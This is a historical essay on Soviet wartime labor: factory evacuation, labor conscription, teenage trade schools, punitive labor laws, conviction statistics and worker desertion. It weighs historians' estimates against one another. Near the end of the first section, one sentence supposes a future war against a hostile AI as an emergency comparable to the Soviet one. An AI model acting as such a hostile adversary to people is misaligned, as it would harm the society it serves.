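# Forced labor, starvation rations and coercion behind Soviet wartime output

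## What did Soviet industry have to recover from, and with which workers?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and by the end of that year its army held the western lands where about two in every five Soviet citizens had lived. Yet in 1942 Soviet factories made more tanks, guns and combat aircraft than Germany did. To reach that output, Joseph Stalin's government assigned civilians to jobs, often far from home, and jailed many who left them. It put prisoners and deported peoples to work and left most civilians short of food. Historians disagree about how much of the recovery these measures explain.

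### What the invasion took

Haynes, in a review of two books on the home front, reports Soviet historians' estimates of the losses. By December 1941 the invaders had taken only 7.0 percent of the territory of a country that was mostly forest, steppe and tundra. But 74.5 million people, or 39.1 percent of the population, had lived in the occupied area in 1939. The Red Army won back a little ground that winter, then lost more in the south in the summer of 1942. At the low point, in November 1942, the occupied zone covered 8.1 percent of the territory and had been home to 41.9 percent of the population. The population figures count prewar residents. Millions of them had fled east or joined the army before the Germans arrived, so fewer people lived under occupation.

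The west also produced much of the country's food, coal and steel. By November 1941, German forces held about 40 percent of Soviet railways and grain fields and the areas that had produced half of the coal and steel, according to *Putting Up Moscow* (Holmes, 2011), a study of government offices that moved to the provincial city of Kirov.

The Soviet Union had little slack to absorb such a blow. Only a third of its people lived in towns, and more than half of its workers farmed, compared with 20 percent in Germany and 17 percent in the United States. Soviet farms needed many workers to grow a given amount of food, so moving farm workers into the army or factories put the harvest at risk. The figures below, also from Haynes, give the workforce in millions.

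| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working population, with armed forces | 86.8 | 72.9 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Armed forces | 5.0 | 7.1 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Home-front workers | 81.8 | 65.8 | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| Defense industry | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Civilian industry | 12.0 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Construction, trade, transport, services | 18.8 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| Farming | 49.3 | 36.9 | 24.3 | 25.5 |

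Between 1940 and 1942 the home front lost 38 million workers, nearly half its total. The net growth of the armed forces, about 6 million, accounts for a sixth of that loss. Most of the rest lived in territory that Germany had occupied. The army took more workers than its net growth suggests, because it had to replace its dead, wounded and captured. It made more than 15 million call-ups in the first year of the war.

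Defense industry grew by half over the same two years, from 1.8 to 2.7 million workers, while farming and civilian industry each lost about half of theirs. Even in 1942 defense employed only about 6 percent of home-front workers, so staffing the arms plants was a modest task relative to the whole economy. Supplying them with metal, power and bread was harder, because the number of people producing those things had halved. Arms output also rose much faster than the arms workforce, so the extra workers cannot explain the whole increase.

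With so many men at the front, the state filled the gaps with women, teenagers, pensioners, the chronically ill, the disabled and prisoners. Raisa Smelaia was fourteen when her family reached Kazakhstan. She worked twelve-hour day or night shifts in the foundry of a munitions plant while still in the eighth grade. On a collective farm 40 kilometers north of Moscow, Vera Ul'ianova and other women pulled the plough themselves, eight or ten harnessed side by side, because the army had taken the horses as well as the men.

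### The move east

Soviet war plans assumed a fight at the frontier and did not include evacuating the factories behind it. Harrison (2009), in *Industry and the Economy*, describes the evacuation that followed as improvised. On the second day of the war Stalin told the managers of a large tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals, the mountain region between European Russia and Siberia. On the third day he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armor and set up a committee to organize the rest. More than 1,500 enterprises moved by the end of 1941, and a smaller wave followed in the summer of 1942. Nearly half of the factories went to the Urals, and most of the others to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and Central Asia. On a rough estimate, the trains may have carried up to one eighth of Soviet industrial assets.

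No one knows exactly how many people were evacuated with the factories. Goldman and Filtzer (2023), in *Крепость темная и суровая*, the Russian edition of their archival history *Fortress Dark and Stern*, report that over 2,400 industrial enterprises and about 25 million people had been evacuated by the autumn of 1942. Their figure for people is at the top of the range. Holmes reports estimates from 16.5 million upward, which vary because many civilians fled without registering. Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, attributes the long dispute over the number to poor demographic records.

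Some evacuated plants restarted quickly. The Khar'kov tractor factory left Ukraine in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again seven weeks later. Others that had moved in 1941 still stood idle at the end of 1942 because, according to Harrison, they had no workers to operate them. Workers for plants moved to the Urals needed housing, food and some reason to stay.

Overall, the move worked. Soviet munitions output rose to a high level within months and stayed there. Harrison estimates that in 1942 Soviet industry produced 3.5 guns and 2.4 combat aircraft for every one that Germany produced for the eastern front, though the German figures involve guesswork about how Germany split its weapons between fronts. Civilian production fell, and by 1942 the output of food, fuels and metals, which arms plants depended on, was down by half or more, according to *Patriotic War, 1941 to 1945* (Barber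 and Harrison, 2006). Harrison thinks that without the victories and foreign aid that followed, the economy could not have kept this up for more than a few months past the middle of the war.

Few of the towns that received the plants and their workers were ready for them. Kamensk-Ural'skii, in the Urals, grew from 50,000 to 100,000 people within a few weeks in 1941–42. It had no housing for the newcomers, a poor water supply, little medical care and no sewage system. Residents could visit the bathhouse once every 37 days. Even small items were scarce. One factory in Chapaevsk had 1,400 workers to feed and owned 40 spoons, 40 bowls and 60 metal mugs.

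Larger cities had more to share but also came under heavy strain. In January 1942, Kirov, 530 miles northeast of Moscow, had 56,500 evacuees, who made up 30 percent of its inhabitants. Kirov's officials at first handed over scarce buildings to the Commissariat of Education, a ministry evacuated from Moscow. Later they resisted its demands more and more openly to protect what the region had left. A Soviet province could thus push back against the center even during the war, despite the sweeping orders that came out of Moscow.

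### Who gave the orders

Those orders came from the State Defense Committee (GKO). Barber and Harrison write that the invasion was a severe psychological blow to Stalin and that he briefly stopped leading. His subordinates brought him back by forming the GKO, a war cabinet of five men around him. It met at short notice, without written agendas or minutes, and kept only a small staff. Its decisions bound every Soviet organization and citizen, and it sent out representatives with sweeping powers to enforce them. Lavrentii Beria, who headed the NKVD, the secret police that also ran the labor camps, sat on the committee throughout the war.

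The people's commissariats, as Soviet ministries were then called, ranked below the GKO. Goldman and Filtzer list close to fifty of them, including separate ones for tanks, aircraft, ammunition, mortars, coal and the railways. This division made a commissariat responsible for each industry's output, but it also made the commissariats compete for workers. Eight days after the invasion, the government created a Committee to Distribute the Labor Force to count the available people in every region and send them where industry needed them.

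The new committee could promise more workers than it could deliver. Haynes repeats an estimate from Goldman and Filtzer's book that the economy as a whole received just over half of the people mobilized for it in 1943. Even defense industry, which had priority, got 30 percent fewer workers than its allocation. The GKO's formal power was unequaled in Soviet history, but its decrees did not always bring plants all the workers they had been assigned.

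### Three forms of coercion

Soviet civilians met compulsion in several guises, and much confusion comes from calling all of them "coercion". It helps to keep three apart.

Goldman and Filtzer write that the whole able-bodied population, in town and country, was liable to compulsory labor mobilization, under which the state assigned people to jobs. In *Filling the Gaps*, a review of their book, Bloshteyn (2021) retells how the state sent a group of young workers, mostly girls, to the Stalin motor vehicle factory, far from their home town. They lived in bare quarters without bedding, and local thugs repeatedly broke in to beat and rob them.

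Soviet authorities treated people who left war work without permission as deserters and sentenced hundreds of thousands of them to prisons and labor camps during the war.

The squeeze means cutting civilian consumption to supply the war effort. Harrison puts consumption per head on Soviet territory through 1943 at around 40 percent below the prewar level, which was already low after a decade of rearmament. The state squeezed food consumption mainly through the collective farms, which it had imposed on the peasants from 1930. In the First World War, Russian peasants had decided how much of their grain to eat and how much to sell, and the towns had lived badly on the grain that was sold. Under collective farming, the state took its share first and the peasants ate what was left. Some of the 40 percent fall was unavoidable because Germany held so much of the farmland. The squeeze is only the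 part that resulted from Soviet decisions about who should get what remained.

Labor direction, punishment and the squeeze on civilian consumption often came together. A prisoner in a labor camp went where the NKVD sent him, faced punishment if he refused to work, and lived on some of the worst rations in the country. But explaining output requires separating the three, since each acts on something different. Direction changes where people work, punishment discourages them from leaving, and the squeeze frees grain, coal and steel for the army and the arms plants without moving anyone. A government can ration harshly and still let workers change jobs, or tie workers to their jobs and feed them well.

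Forced labor, starvation rations and coercion can also work against each other. When the state sent tens of thousands of people to a town like Kamensk-Ural'skii, it gave them a strong reason to run away, and the police and courts then had to deal with those who fled. A worker too hungry to meet the output norm could lose part of his ration, which weakened him further. For such a worker more pressure meant less output, so total output did not necessarily rise in step with the force applied.

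Finally, little can be inferred about one form of coercion from evidence about another. Goldman and Filtzer describe a dispute between historians who hold that fear and repression drove the Soviet war effort and others who reply that compulsion cannot account for mobilization under such conditions, or for victory. They lean toward the second view, pointing out that most workers stayed at their posts although prosecutors, factory managers and collective farm chairmen were often unable or unwilling to enforce the labor laws. This is a strong argument about punishment, since a threat is weak if officials seldom carry it out. But it barely addresses the direction of labor or the squeeze on collective farms. A worker who stayed at her lathe out of patriotism might still have been sent there under a mobilization order, and she still ate bread that the state had taken from a collective farm on its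 own terms.

Each form of coercion has to be assessed separately for how much it added to the arms recovery of 1942 and how much harm it did. Factories built for mass production before the war, patriotic feeling, fear of German rule, and Allied aid also contributed to the recovery. If coercion accounted for much of it, a present-day society that could not or would not use coercion might mobilize less well in a comparable emergency, such as a war against a hostile AI. If coercion contributed little, or wasted as much labor as it raised, the Soviet record is a poor reason to think that such a society would need it.

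## How did the state conscript workers and move them to the factories?

In the 1930s Soviet factories recruited peasants by contract. A collective farmer signed an agreement with an enterprise and registered it with his farm, though many villagers left for the towns without one. By the end of the decade a growing number of people's commissariats had recruiters competing for the same workers. Romanov (2016), in *Labor Mobility and the Labor Market in the USSR during the Great Patriotic War* (the Russian name for the war with Germany), reports that to remedy this, Gosplan, the state planning agency, proposed in May 1940 a central committee with provincial branches to count and distribute workers. The government set one up only after the Germans had invaded.

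The state set up a committee to conscript workers and move them to the factories on 30 June 1941. Sokolov's *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry* gives the date as 30 November, which is probably a mistake. Zemskov's *The Organization of Labor and the Tightening of Labor Law* (2014) gives the June date, as do Romanov, who cites the government's resolution of that day, and Goldman and Filtzer, who used the committee's own papers. The committee's first chairman, P. G. Moskatov, already ran the state's trade schools for teenagers, and the NKVD was represented on the committee.

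At first the committee moved few people. In the second half of 1941 it sent 120,850 workers to war plants, heavy industry, priority building sites and transport, while plants in the Novosibirsk region of Siberia alone took in about 128,000 called-up workers. Romanov concludes that local authorities ran most of the mobilization on their own initiative. The army's manpower rolls also supplied far more labor than the committee did. More than 700,000 men who were liable for service but unfit for combat went to mines, oil fields, steelworks, war plants and railways in construction battalions and work columns.

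Many other people came without a summons. Zemskov counts about 500,000 housewives and 360,000 pupils from the upper school grades who took jobs in the second half of 1941. His figures are from Soviet publications of the 1940s, whose writers had every reason to present new workers as volunteers. Some may have been pressured, but they started before the central system for directing labor was working properly.

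The state also got more work out of people in their existing jobs. A decree of 26 June 1941 cancelled leave and allowed managers to impose overtime, up to an eleven-hour day in a six-day week. Zemskov repeats an estimate that these measures let plants use about a third more of their capacity in the first months of the war.

### The decree of February 1942

On 13 February 1942 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet decreed compulsory labor mobilization nationwide. The decree covered able-bodied townspeople (men aged 16 to 55 and women aged 16 to 45) who did not already work for a state enterprise or office. The government could assign them to factories and building sites in their own towns. Plants making aircraft, tanks, weapons and ammunition had priority, as did the metal, chemical and fuel industries.

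The call-up exempted students, teenagers of 16 to 18 whom the state intended to draft into trade schools, and mothers of children under eight if nobody else in the family could look after the child. Anyone else who evaded the call-up faced prosecution.

As written, the decree was fairly mild, requiring townspeople without jobs to take work nearby. According to Romanov, officials soon went well beyond it, serving notices on villagers and on children still at school, and sending recruits to other towns and regions.

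### From request to workbench

A mobilization order began when a plant that was short of workers reported its needs to its people's commissariat, which combined the requests of all its plants and applied to the labor committee. The committee compared the applications with its count of people without jobs and drafted a plan. After the February decree, only the Council of People's Commissars, the Soviet cabinet, could authorize a call-up for the priority industries.

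The committee worked through bureaus attached to regional and city governments, which grew in number from 156 at the start of 1942 to 427 by the middle of 1944. Local soviets, the councils that governed towns and districts, received quotas from above and decided which households would supply the workers. For much of 1942 other agencies were also mobilizing people in the countryside, and Zemskov thinks this overlap made it harder to keep track of labor and use it sensibly. The committee took charge of mobilization in both town and country only at the end of that year.

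Recruits bound for another region travelled alongside evacuees, soldiers and deportees. Goldman and Filtzer describe outbreaks of typhus, dysentery, measles and tuberculosis in the overcrowded trains, stations and ports. On arrival, the newcomers often found hastily built barracks without kitchens, toilets, heating or running water. Plant managers had to provide food, clothing and child care as well as beds, and the canteen replaced the family kitchen.

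Many of the new workers had never used a machine. A young woman at a plant in Molotov (now Perm) wrote to the front about a boy of fourteen or fifteen who stood on two boxes to reach the spindle of his machine and threw his whole weight on the lever to change speed. She wanted to encourage soldiers, so she may have exaggerated in his favor, but boys and girls like him were common. By the end of 1942, people under 18 made up 15 percent of wage and salary earners, up from 6 percent in 1939. The share of women among metal turners rose from 16 percent at the beginning of 1941 to 33 percent at the end of 1942.

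Sokolov writes that labor productivity fell on a large scale as women and teenagers replaced skilled men and factories moved east. Arms plants were an exception, since their output grew much faster than their workforce. Conscription supplied them with workers, but something else must have raised output per worker.

### The labor reserve schools

The state had a separate draft for teenagers, which began before the war. In October 1940 it combined trade schools, railway schools and short factory courses into a single system of labor reserves. Graduates had to work for four years where the state sent them and could not resign. The schools' yearly intakes are listed below with the committee's other call-ups. The figures are Zemskov's, in thousands, with the total for 1942 corrected for a misprint.

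| | Permanent jobs in industry, construction and transport | Labor reserve schools | Seasonal work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 734 | 826 | 1,396 | 2,956 |
| 1943 | 891 | 771 | 2,039 | 3,700 |
| 1944 | 1,113 | 500 | 2,227 | 3,840 |
| January–July 1945 | 273 | 25 | 1,089 | 1,387 |
| Whole period | 3,010 | 2,121 | 6,751 | 11,883 |

Sokolov gives different intakes for the schools, putting the 826,000 under 1941 and only about 50,000 under 1944. Zemskov's series is the better one, because Sokolov's yearly figures add up to less than the 2.1 million he gives as the total.

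In 1942 the schools took in more people than the committee sent directly to permanent jobs. Some 2.5 million trainees attended them during the war. About 42 percent trained for metalworking, the trade that arms plants needed most, and another 26 percent for building and related work. The schools filled slightly more places than the government had ordered, which the committee never managed for adult jobs. But the teenagers needed months of training before they became skilled workers, and some ran away before finishing, which the courts could punish.

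More than half of the committee's call-ups were for seasonal work, such as harvesting, logging or cutting peat. The totals count call-ups, so a woman sent to the harvest in three successive summers presumably appears three times. Haynes gives a larger figure of some 15 million people mobilized on the home front, which covers more groups, including prisoners and workers whom the state moved out of industries it could no longer supply. Neither total measures how many workers industry gained.

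### Running out of townspeople

The first recruits came from the towns. In August 1940 Gosplan had counted about 7 million townspeople without jobs, mostly housewives and young people reaching working age. Romanov estimates that early in the war the unoccupied regions had about 10 million potential workers, including evacuees, though some were too ill to work or had small children.

He exaggerates the shortage by comparing this pool with the nearly 13 million vacancies that he says opened by the end of 1942. That figure appears to be the fall in the number of wage and salary earners since 1940, and many of those jobs were behind German lines, where the state was not trying to fill them. Even by a generous estimate, though, the pool could not cover the army's continuing demands. By 1943, according to Zemskov, the towns had almost no unemployed people left to call up, especially in the east.

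The state therefore turned to the villages. Country people made up 23 percent of those whom the committee called up for permanent jobs in 1942, 59 percent in 1943 and 62 percent in 1944. Meanwhile, under a decree of April 1942, the authorities sent townspeople, many of whom had never farmed, to work on the collective farms at sowing and harvest.

Central Asia was one of the last large reserves of labor. *The Labor System in Crisis*, a chapter of Goldman and Filtzer's book, describes how the state sent hundreds of thousands of Central Asian peasants to towns in the east of the country, where they joined workers from more than fifty national and ethnic groups in factories, mines and logging camps. The army helped to find these workers. *Labor Conscripts from Central Asian Military District in the Urals, 1942–1944* (Potemkina, Koldomasov and Zharkynbaeva, 2025) studies people supplied by one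 of its regional commands. Some went to building sites and factories in the southern Urals, the subject of Shmyrov's dissertation. The conscripts ate potatoes, black bread and groats instead of the rice, mutton and cottonseed oil they had eaten at home, and the cold damaged their health.

As the Red Army advanced, the state also began calling up people in liberated areas. Some had to go east, but many more stayed to rebuild, because the industrial workforce stood at 17 percent of its prewar size in the liberated parts of Russia and in Ukraine, and at 6 percent in Belarus. Priorities changed quickly. According to Romanov's regional figures, the Volga region, the Urals, Siberia and the Far East received 46 percent of the committee's permanent recruits in 1942 and 10 percent in 1944, when the western republics received 47 percent.

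Romanov also finds that 96.7 percent of the people the committee placed in permanent and seasonal jobs moved within their own region, and only about 320,000 crossed into another. But Soviet regions were enormous, so a villager could travel hundreds of kilometers without leaving one. The count may also omit many Central Asians, if the committee did not record people called up through the army. Still, most labor mobilization was more local and more temporary than the famous cases suggest.

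### How many recruits arrived

Between February 1942 and July 1945 the government ordered the committee to fill 4.1 million permanent jobs. By its own records, the committee filled 3 million of them, or 72.6 percent. It did better with seasonal work, filling 87.2 percent of the jobs. One likely reason is that villages expected their timber cutters back in spring, while a worker sent to a tank plant might be gone for the rest of the war.

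The estimate for 1943 given earlier is lower, at just over half for the whole economy and 70 percent for defense industry. The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. The committee's records could include people who set out but never arrived, while the 1943 estimate compares the number called up with the number employers received. If so, 72.6 percent overstates the share of those called up who reached an employer.

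In *The Soviet Home Front during the Great Patriotic War*, a review of recent research, Khlevniuk (2022) gives several reasons for the failures of labor mobilization. The country had nearly exhausted its labor reserves. Villages that had already lost most of their men resisted further call-ups, and local authorities took their side, since farms still owed the state grain however many workers they had given up. Mobilization had also become so broad that it included people who could not do the work they were called up for. Planners wasted some of the labor they raised by sending workers from one region to another while other workers traveled the opposite way.

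By 1943 local soviets, collective farms and industry were competing for the same people, and the leaders of the Central Asian republics wanted their citizens sent home. Unfilled orders for workers piled up until, in Goldman and Filtzer's account, little remained of the planning. Some recruits disappeared before they reached the factory. Hundreds of thousands more arrived and then fled home, and others fell ill or died of hunger and disease. Romanov judges the system more favorably, arguing that it directed scarce workers to defense and heavy industry and that the big war plants in the rear had most of the workers they needed by the end of the war. Both accounts can be right, because a plant with first claim on recruits could fill its jobs while the system as a whole fell far behind on its orders.

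In 1943, a defense plant allocated 1,000 workers could expect to receive roughly 700 on average, and an ordinary employer little more than 500. Employers also had trouble keeping workers. That year the committee called up about 1.7 million people, 891,000 for permanent jobs and 771,000 for the labor reserve schools. Yet the number of people working in industry, construction, trade, transport and services grew by only about 0.6 million, according to the figures Haynes reports, and part of that growth came from territory the army had just won back.

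For every ten people called up, at most about four added to the workforce. The others were still in training, had never arrived, or replaced people who had gone to the army, fallen ill, died or run away. The statistics do not separate these groups, so they cannot show how much labor the state lost through its own harshness. But the state had to conscript on a very large scale just to keep the workforce from shrinking.

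Munitions output had already reached a high level in 1942. That year the committee found 734,000 people for permanent jobs, more than three quarters of them from the towns. The defense industry grew by about 800,000 workers between 1941 and 1942, so the call-ups were large enough to have contributed to the arms recovery, although some recruits went to coal, steel, construction and transport. The turn to the villages and the largest shortfalls came mostly in 1943, when the arms plants were already running at full capacity. Those later call-ups may have helped to keep output high, but they came too late to explain its rise.

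## What happened to workers who quit or came late?

In the 1930s Soviet workers changed jobs often, in search of better pay or a room, and planners could not count on a plant having the workers it needed. From 1938 the government tried to keep people in their jobs, at first with paperwork and dismissals and by the end of 1941 with the threat of years in a labor camp.

### The laws

| Date of decree | Offense | Who judged it | Penalty |
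|---|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | Missing work, or arriving 20 minutes late | Manager | Dismissal |
| 26 June 1940 | Missing work, or arriving 20 minutes late | People's court | Up to six months' corrective labor, with up to 25 percent of pay withheld |
| 26 June 1940 | Quitting without permission | People's court | Two to four months in prison |
| 26 December 1941 | Leaving a job in war industry | Military tribunal | Five to eight years' imprisonment |

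A decree of 20 December 1938 had made work books compulsory. The personnel department recorded in them each worker's jobs, pay, awards and punishments, along with the reason for every dismissal, so a new employer could see why someone had left the last job. But managers had to dismiss absentees, so workers who wanted to leave could easily do so by staying at home until the plant fired them.

After the decree of June 1940, workers could no longer leave a job by being dismissed for absence. Absentees were instead sent to the people's courts, the lowest Soviet courts. The decree lengthened the working day, for many workers from seven hours to eight, and forbade them to change employers without the director's permission. The director had to release workers who were retiring, had won a place at a college, or had become too ill for their job and could not be given another suitable one.

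The decree on absence, which appears in English in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hours Lengthened and Freedom to Change Work Lost*, punished absentees with "corrective labor," which meant doing the same job at the same plant for less money. The court could withhold up to 25 percent of their wages. The decree did not mention food, but according to Papkov's *Strafjustiz an der Arbeitsfront in der UdSSR in den Jahren 1941–1945*, a study of the labor tribunals that draws mainly on Siberian archives, the government added a cut in the bread ration in October 1942. Sokolov describes the penalty differently, in one passage as a cut to a quarter of pay and in another as a 25 percent cut in both pay and food rations.

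Under the factory rules of January 1941, which appear in the International Commission of Jurists' *Recht in Fesseln* (1955), absence included more than missing a shift. Workers also counted as absent if they lost more than 20 minutes by returning late from lunch or leaving early, were less than 20 minutes late three times in a month, or came to work drunk.

The courts had five days to deal with each case, but managers and judges were reluctant from the start to enforce the law. *Советское уголовное законодательство по трудовым преступлениям и особенности его правоприменения (1940–1956)* (Khatanzeiskaia, 2024), a study of how the Soviet state enforced its labor laws, gives the fullest account. In July 1940 the Communist Party's leaders complained that directors were covering up absences by granting two or three days of unpaid leave, and that judges were letting offenders off with a reprimand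 or a suspended sentence. The country's chief prosecutor soon lost his post. From August judges heard these cases without the lay assessors who normally sat with them, and directors had to send the file to court by the day after the offense. By the middle of November the courts had convicted almost 1.6 million people.

The decree of December 1941 treated workers in war industry as mobilized for the duration of the war and treated those who left as deserters. It covered plants making aircraft, tanks, weapons, ammunition, warships and military chemicals, as well as their suppliers. During 1942 the government extended it to coal and oil, the railways, steel, shipping and textiles. Beria, who headed the NKVD during the war, reported in 1946 that the decree applied to more than 7 million people.

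Courts could also try children. A secret decree of May 1941 had lowered the age of criminal responsibility for all offenses to fourteen. It was so secret that some judges in Novosibirsk had still not heard of it by December and were overturning sentences on fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds. From the summer of 1942, workers under sixteen who ran away from war plants faced up to a year in a labor colony instead of the adult sentence.

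### How many people did the courts convict?

The table gives Zemskov's conviction figures, in thousands, as Sokolov prints them, except for a correction to the 1940 number for quitting. Sokolov's table has 311,648, but his text has 322,000 and Khatanzeiskaia has 321,648, so his table contains a misprint.

| | Absence and lateness (June 1940 decree) | Quitting (June 1940 decree) | Leaving war industry (December 1941 decree) |
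|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 (second half) | 1,770 | 322 | – |
| 1941 | 1,458 | 311 | – |
| 1942 | 1,275 | 297 | 121 |
| 1943 | 962 | 160 | 383 |
| 1944 | 893 | 168 | 321 |
| 1945 | 942 | 117 | 93 |

Sokolov's table correctly lists 321,008 people punished under the December decree in 1944. His text says about 93,000, but that is the figure for 1945, which he uses correctly in the next paragraph. The prosecutors kept a separate count that was lower in most years, and even they recorded 242,768 convictions for 1944. The error in the text makes the tribunals appear to have wound down a year before they did.

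The three columns total 9.6 million convictions from mid-1940 to the end of 1945. The prosecutors counted 9.1 million, and Haynes takes a total of 9.8 million from Goldman and Filtzer.

Those figures are for convictions, and fewer people were convicted. Papkov finds that the courts convicted many workers at the big Siberian plants two or three times. Haynes therefore overstates the reach of the laws when he equates 9.8 million convictions with a third of the urban labor force. Khatanzeiskaia cites a lower estimate by Khlevniuk, that the courts passed more than 7.5 million sentences during the war, on about a quarter of all workers and employees. If that share also comes from dividing sentences by workers, it is too high as well.

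About three quarters of the convictions were for absence or lateness, and these offenders lost pay. One senior prosecutor wrote in 1946 that the sentence amounted to a fine in installments, but it also left a criminal record and broke the worker's record of continuous service, on which some benefits depended. The courts grew harsher in the first few months. They gave terms of three to six months to 38.5 percent of convicted absentees in August 1940 and to 77.5 percent by mid-November.

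Between January 1942 and March 1943, courts convicted 26 percent of the workforce at one weapons plant of absence, along with 22 percent at a tank plant and 41 percent at an ammunition plant. Viktor Bochkov, the chief prosecutor, told the government in April 1943 that a criminal record was losing its meaning because so many workers had one. He also reported that cutting an absentee's bread ration worked much better than taking him to court. He wanted to end prosecution for these offenses and let plant directors punish workers themselves, but the government kept the law.

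### Sentences in absentia

Quitting was harder to punish than absence because the offender had left. When a worker disappeared from a war plant, the director had until the next day to send the prosecutor a file with the worker's identity papers. An order of October 1942 gave the police five days to find the person. If they failed, the file went to a military tribunal, which tried the worker in absentia.

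Trials in absentia produced many sentences but few prisoners. A party inspection in March 1943 covered three groups of tribunals that had convicted about 78,500 people in absentia. The police had found 4,847 of them, or 6 percent. In the Cheliabinsk region of the Urals, the tribunals sentenced 719 absent workers in the first half of 1942, and the police found none. Papkov reports that in Siberia the share of defendants tried in absentia rose to between 70 and 90 percent.

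The December decree was slow to take effect. The tribunals sentenced an average of 2,652 people a month in the first half of 1942, and 29,508 that December. The five-day rule probably caused much of the increase, along with the extension of the decree to new industries that autumn. But Soviet arms output had already risen to a high level by then. While it was rising, the tribunals sentenced about 16,000 people for desertion, a very small share of the 2.7 million workers in the defense industry, though fear of a five-year sentence may have kept others at work.

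The police put great effort into searching for fugitives. In the Novosibirsk region they raided markets, stations and hostels, checked papers in people's homes, searched the forests for dugouts and fishermen's huts, and watched the riverbanks for deserters travelling by boat. Between January and September 1943 they checked 542,247 people, not counting those whose papers they inspected at home, and caught 8,133 deserters. Over those months the number of fugitives on the region's wanted list rose to 31,601.

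Some workers reported as deserters had not deserted. At an automobile plant in the Gor'kii region, the prosecutor dropped 137 of 734 cases that the management had sent him. Eighteen of the accused were in the army, ten were ill and eight were studying. He dropped another 53 because of the workers' living conditions, as some slept in the workshops without proper clothes or shoes. Young workers sometimes went home to their villages for warm clothing, not thinking of it as desertion, and came back to find that a tribunal had sentenced them.

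In the Novosibirsk region in 1943, 70 to 75 percent of the fugitives convicted by the tribunals were under 25, and 55 to 60 percent were women. Many were villagers in their first factory job. One of the region's largest plants, Combine 179, made ammunition and housed more than 7,000 workers in barracks, dugouts and tents that officials described as infested and falling apart. Another 1,664 lived in attics. That year, 4,748 people, a fifth of the workforce, left the plant without permission.

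### Why managers broke the law

The June 1940 decree made it a crime for a director to shield an absentee or to hire someone who had quit illegally. Many directors did so anyway. Defense plants were getting fewer workers than the planners had promised, so their managers had good reason not to ask skilled fitters where they had come from. At the Uralmash works in the Urals, 1,172 people left without permission during four months of 1942, and the courts convicted 448 of them.

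In the summer of 1944 investigators found that two Moscow plants had taken in 43 workers from an aircraft factory in Nizhnii Tagil. A former shop head from that factory, who had moved to Moscow without the proper papers, wrote to his old subordinates urging them to follow and promising to help them find work. The assistant director of one of the Moscow plants, a security service officer, arranged with a local army recruiter to disguise the newcomers as mobilized men and sent him less skilled workers in return. When an investigator came to the other plant to arrest a deserter, the chief engineer had the deserter hidden in the yard. Several of the managers went to labor camps.

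These workers had broken the law but were still making arms. Sokolov makes the same point about deserters in general, many of whom had jobs other than the ones the state had assigned them. Poaching of this kind hurt the plant in Nizhnii Tagil and helped the ones in Moscow. The war effort lost more when a trained worker went back to a village, where people also sheltered fugitives. One collective farm chairman in the Penza region even made 23 of his farmers quit their factory jobs by threatening to take away their household plots.

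On 29 June 1944 the government barred the tribunals from trying people in absentia, ordered a preliminary investigation in every case, and told prosecutors to pursue those who hid or hired deserters. For a while the police caught more people. In the Novosibirsk region they found 5,877 deserters in two months, about 50 percent more than in the first half of the year. Papkov finds that people went on leaving the plants as before.

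By then the government had started offering deserters leniency if they returned to work. In November 1944 the GKO secretly dropped 900 cases against deserters in the Novosibirsk region, who went back to war plants after signing a warning about what would follow if they ran away again. On 30 December it offered an amnesty to everyone who had fled a war plant, if they returned by 15 February 1945. Sokolov cites a letter from Viacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, that put the number of deserters sentenced in absentia and still at large at about 200,000. That looks low, because the tribunals had passed some 825,000 sentences by the end of 1944. If they passed 60 percent of these in absentia and the police found one absentee in twenty, more than 400,000 should have been missing. Repeat offenders, mistaken cases and overturned sentences may account for part of the gap, but the authorities probably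 did not know the true number.

### Did repression fail?

Goldman and Filtzer write of "the failure of repression" and call the wartime labor laws "more repressive on paper than in practice". Haynes objects that this is a strange way to describe 9.8 million convictions. Goldman and Filtzer themselves estimate that the state sent about 385,000 labor deserters to the Gulag, and Haynes asks whether that is really a small number.

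The estimate is plausible. If about 40 percent of the people whom the tribunals convicted between 1942 and 1945 were present in court, some 370,000 would have gone into custody, and the police caught others later. In July 1945 the government declared an amnesty to mark the victory over Germany and released 221,719 people serving sentences under the December decree, the largest group among the prisoners it freed. Khatanzeiskaia writes that hundreds of thousands never came back from the camps. Many certainly died there, but her claim is hard to reconcile with the estimate and the amnesty figure, which leave about 160,000 people to cover deaths, earlier releases and everyone still imprisoned.

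Haynes is right about the amount of force. Few people who fled received a camp sentence, but a seventeen-year-old who was caught still got five years. But Goldman and Filtzer mainly ask whether the laws kept people at work. The number of convictions doesn't show this, because a high number could mean that the state was punishing people effectively or that the threat was not working.

In *Deserters from the Labor Front*, a 2019 article that Khatanzeiskaia summarizes, Khlevniuk argues that the government punished workers because it had little to offer them as an incentive, and finds that people ignored the labor decrees about as widely as officials enforced them. In *Listening to the Soviet Union's "Silent" Majority* (2023), he argues that evasion was a way to survive and that, paradoxically, it strengthened the system to some degree. The Moscow plants suggest how this could happen. If every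 director had reported every late worker and turned away every fugitive, the arms plants would have lost people they badly needed. Starving workers who could slip away for a few days to find food may also have lasted longer.

The best evidence that the laws kept workers in their jobs is from before the war. In ferrous metallurgy (iron and steel making), 6.6 percent of workers left their jobs each month just before the June 1940 decree, but only 1.9 percent did by the end of the year. The decree probably kept fewer workers from leaving than this suggests, because dismissals for absence, which it abolished, seem to have accounted for 4.2 of the 6.6 points. Departures for other reasons fell only from about 2.4 percent to 1.9 percent. Still, some of the people dismissed before June had surely missed work in order to be fired, and the decree stopped them from leaving that way.

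It is less clear whether the improvement lasted. At Combine 179, about 1.7 percent of the workforce ran away per month in 1943. Total turnover was higher, because that figure leaves out workers who joined the army, fell ill or died. This was only one plant in another industry, but its workers ran away at a much lower rate than steelworkers had left their jobs in peacetime, even though their housing was dreadful. The courts and tribunals convicted about 418,000 people of leaving their jobs in 1942 and 543,000 in 1943, so the threat of a long sentence did not end the problem.

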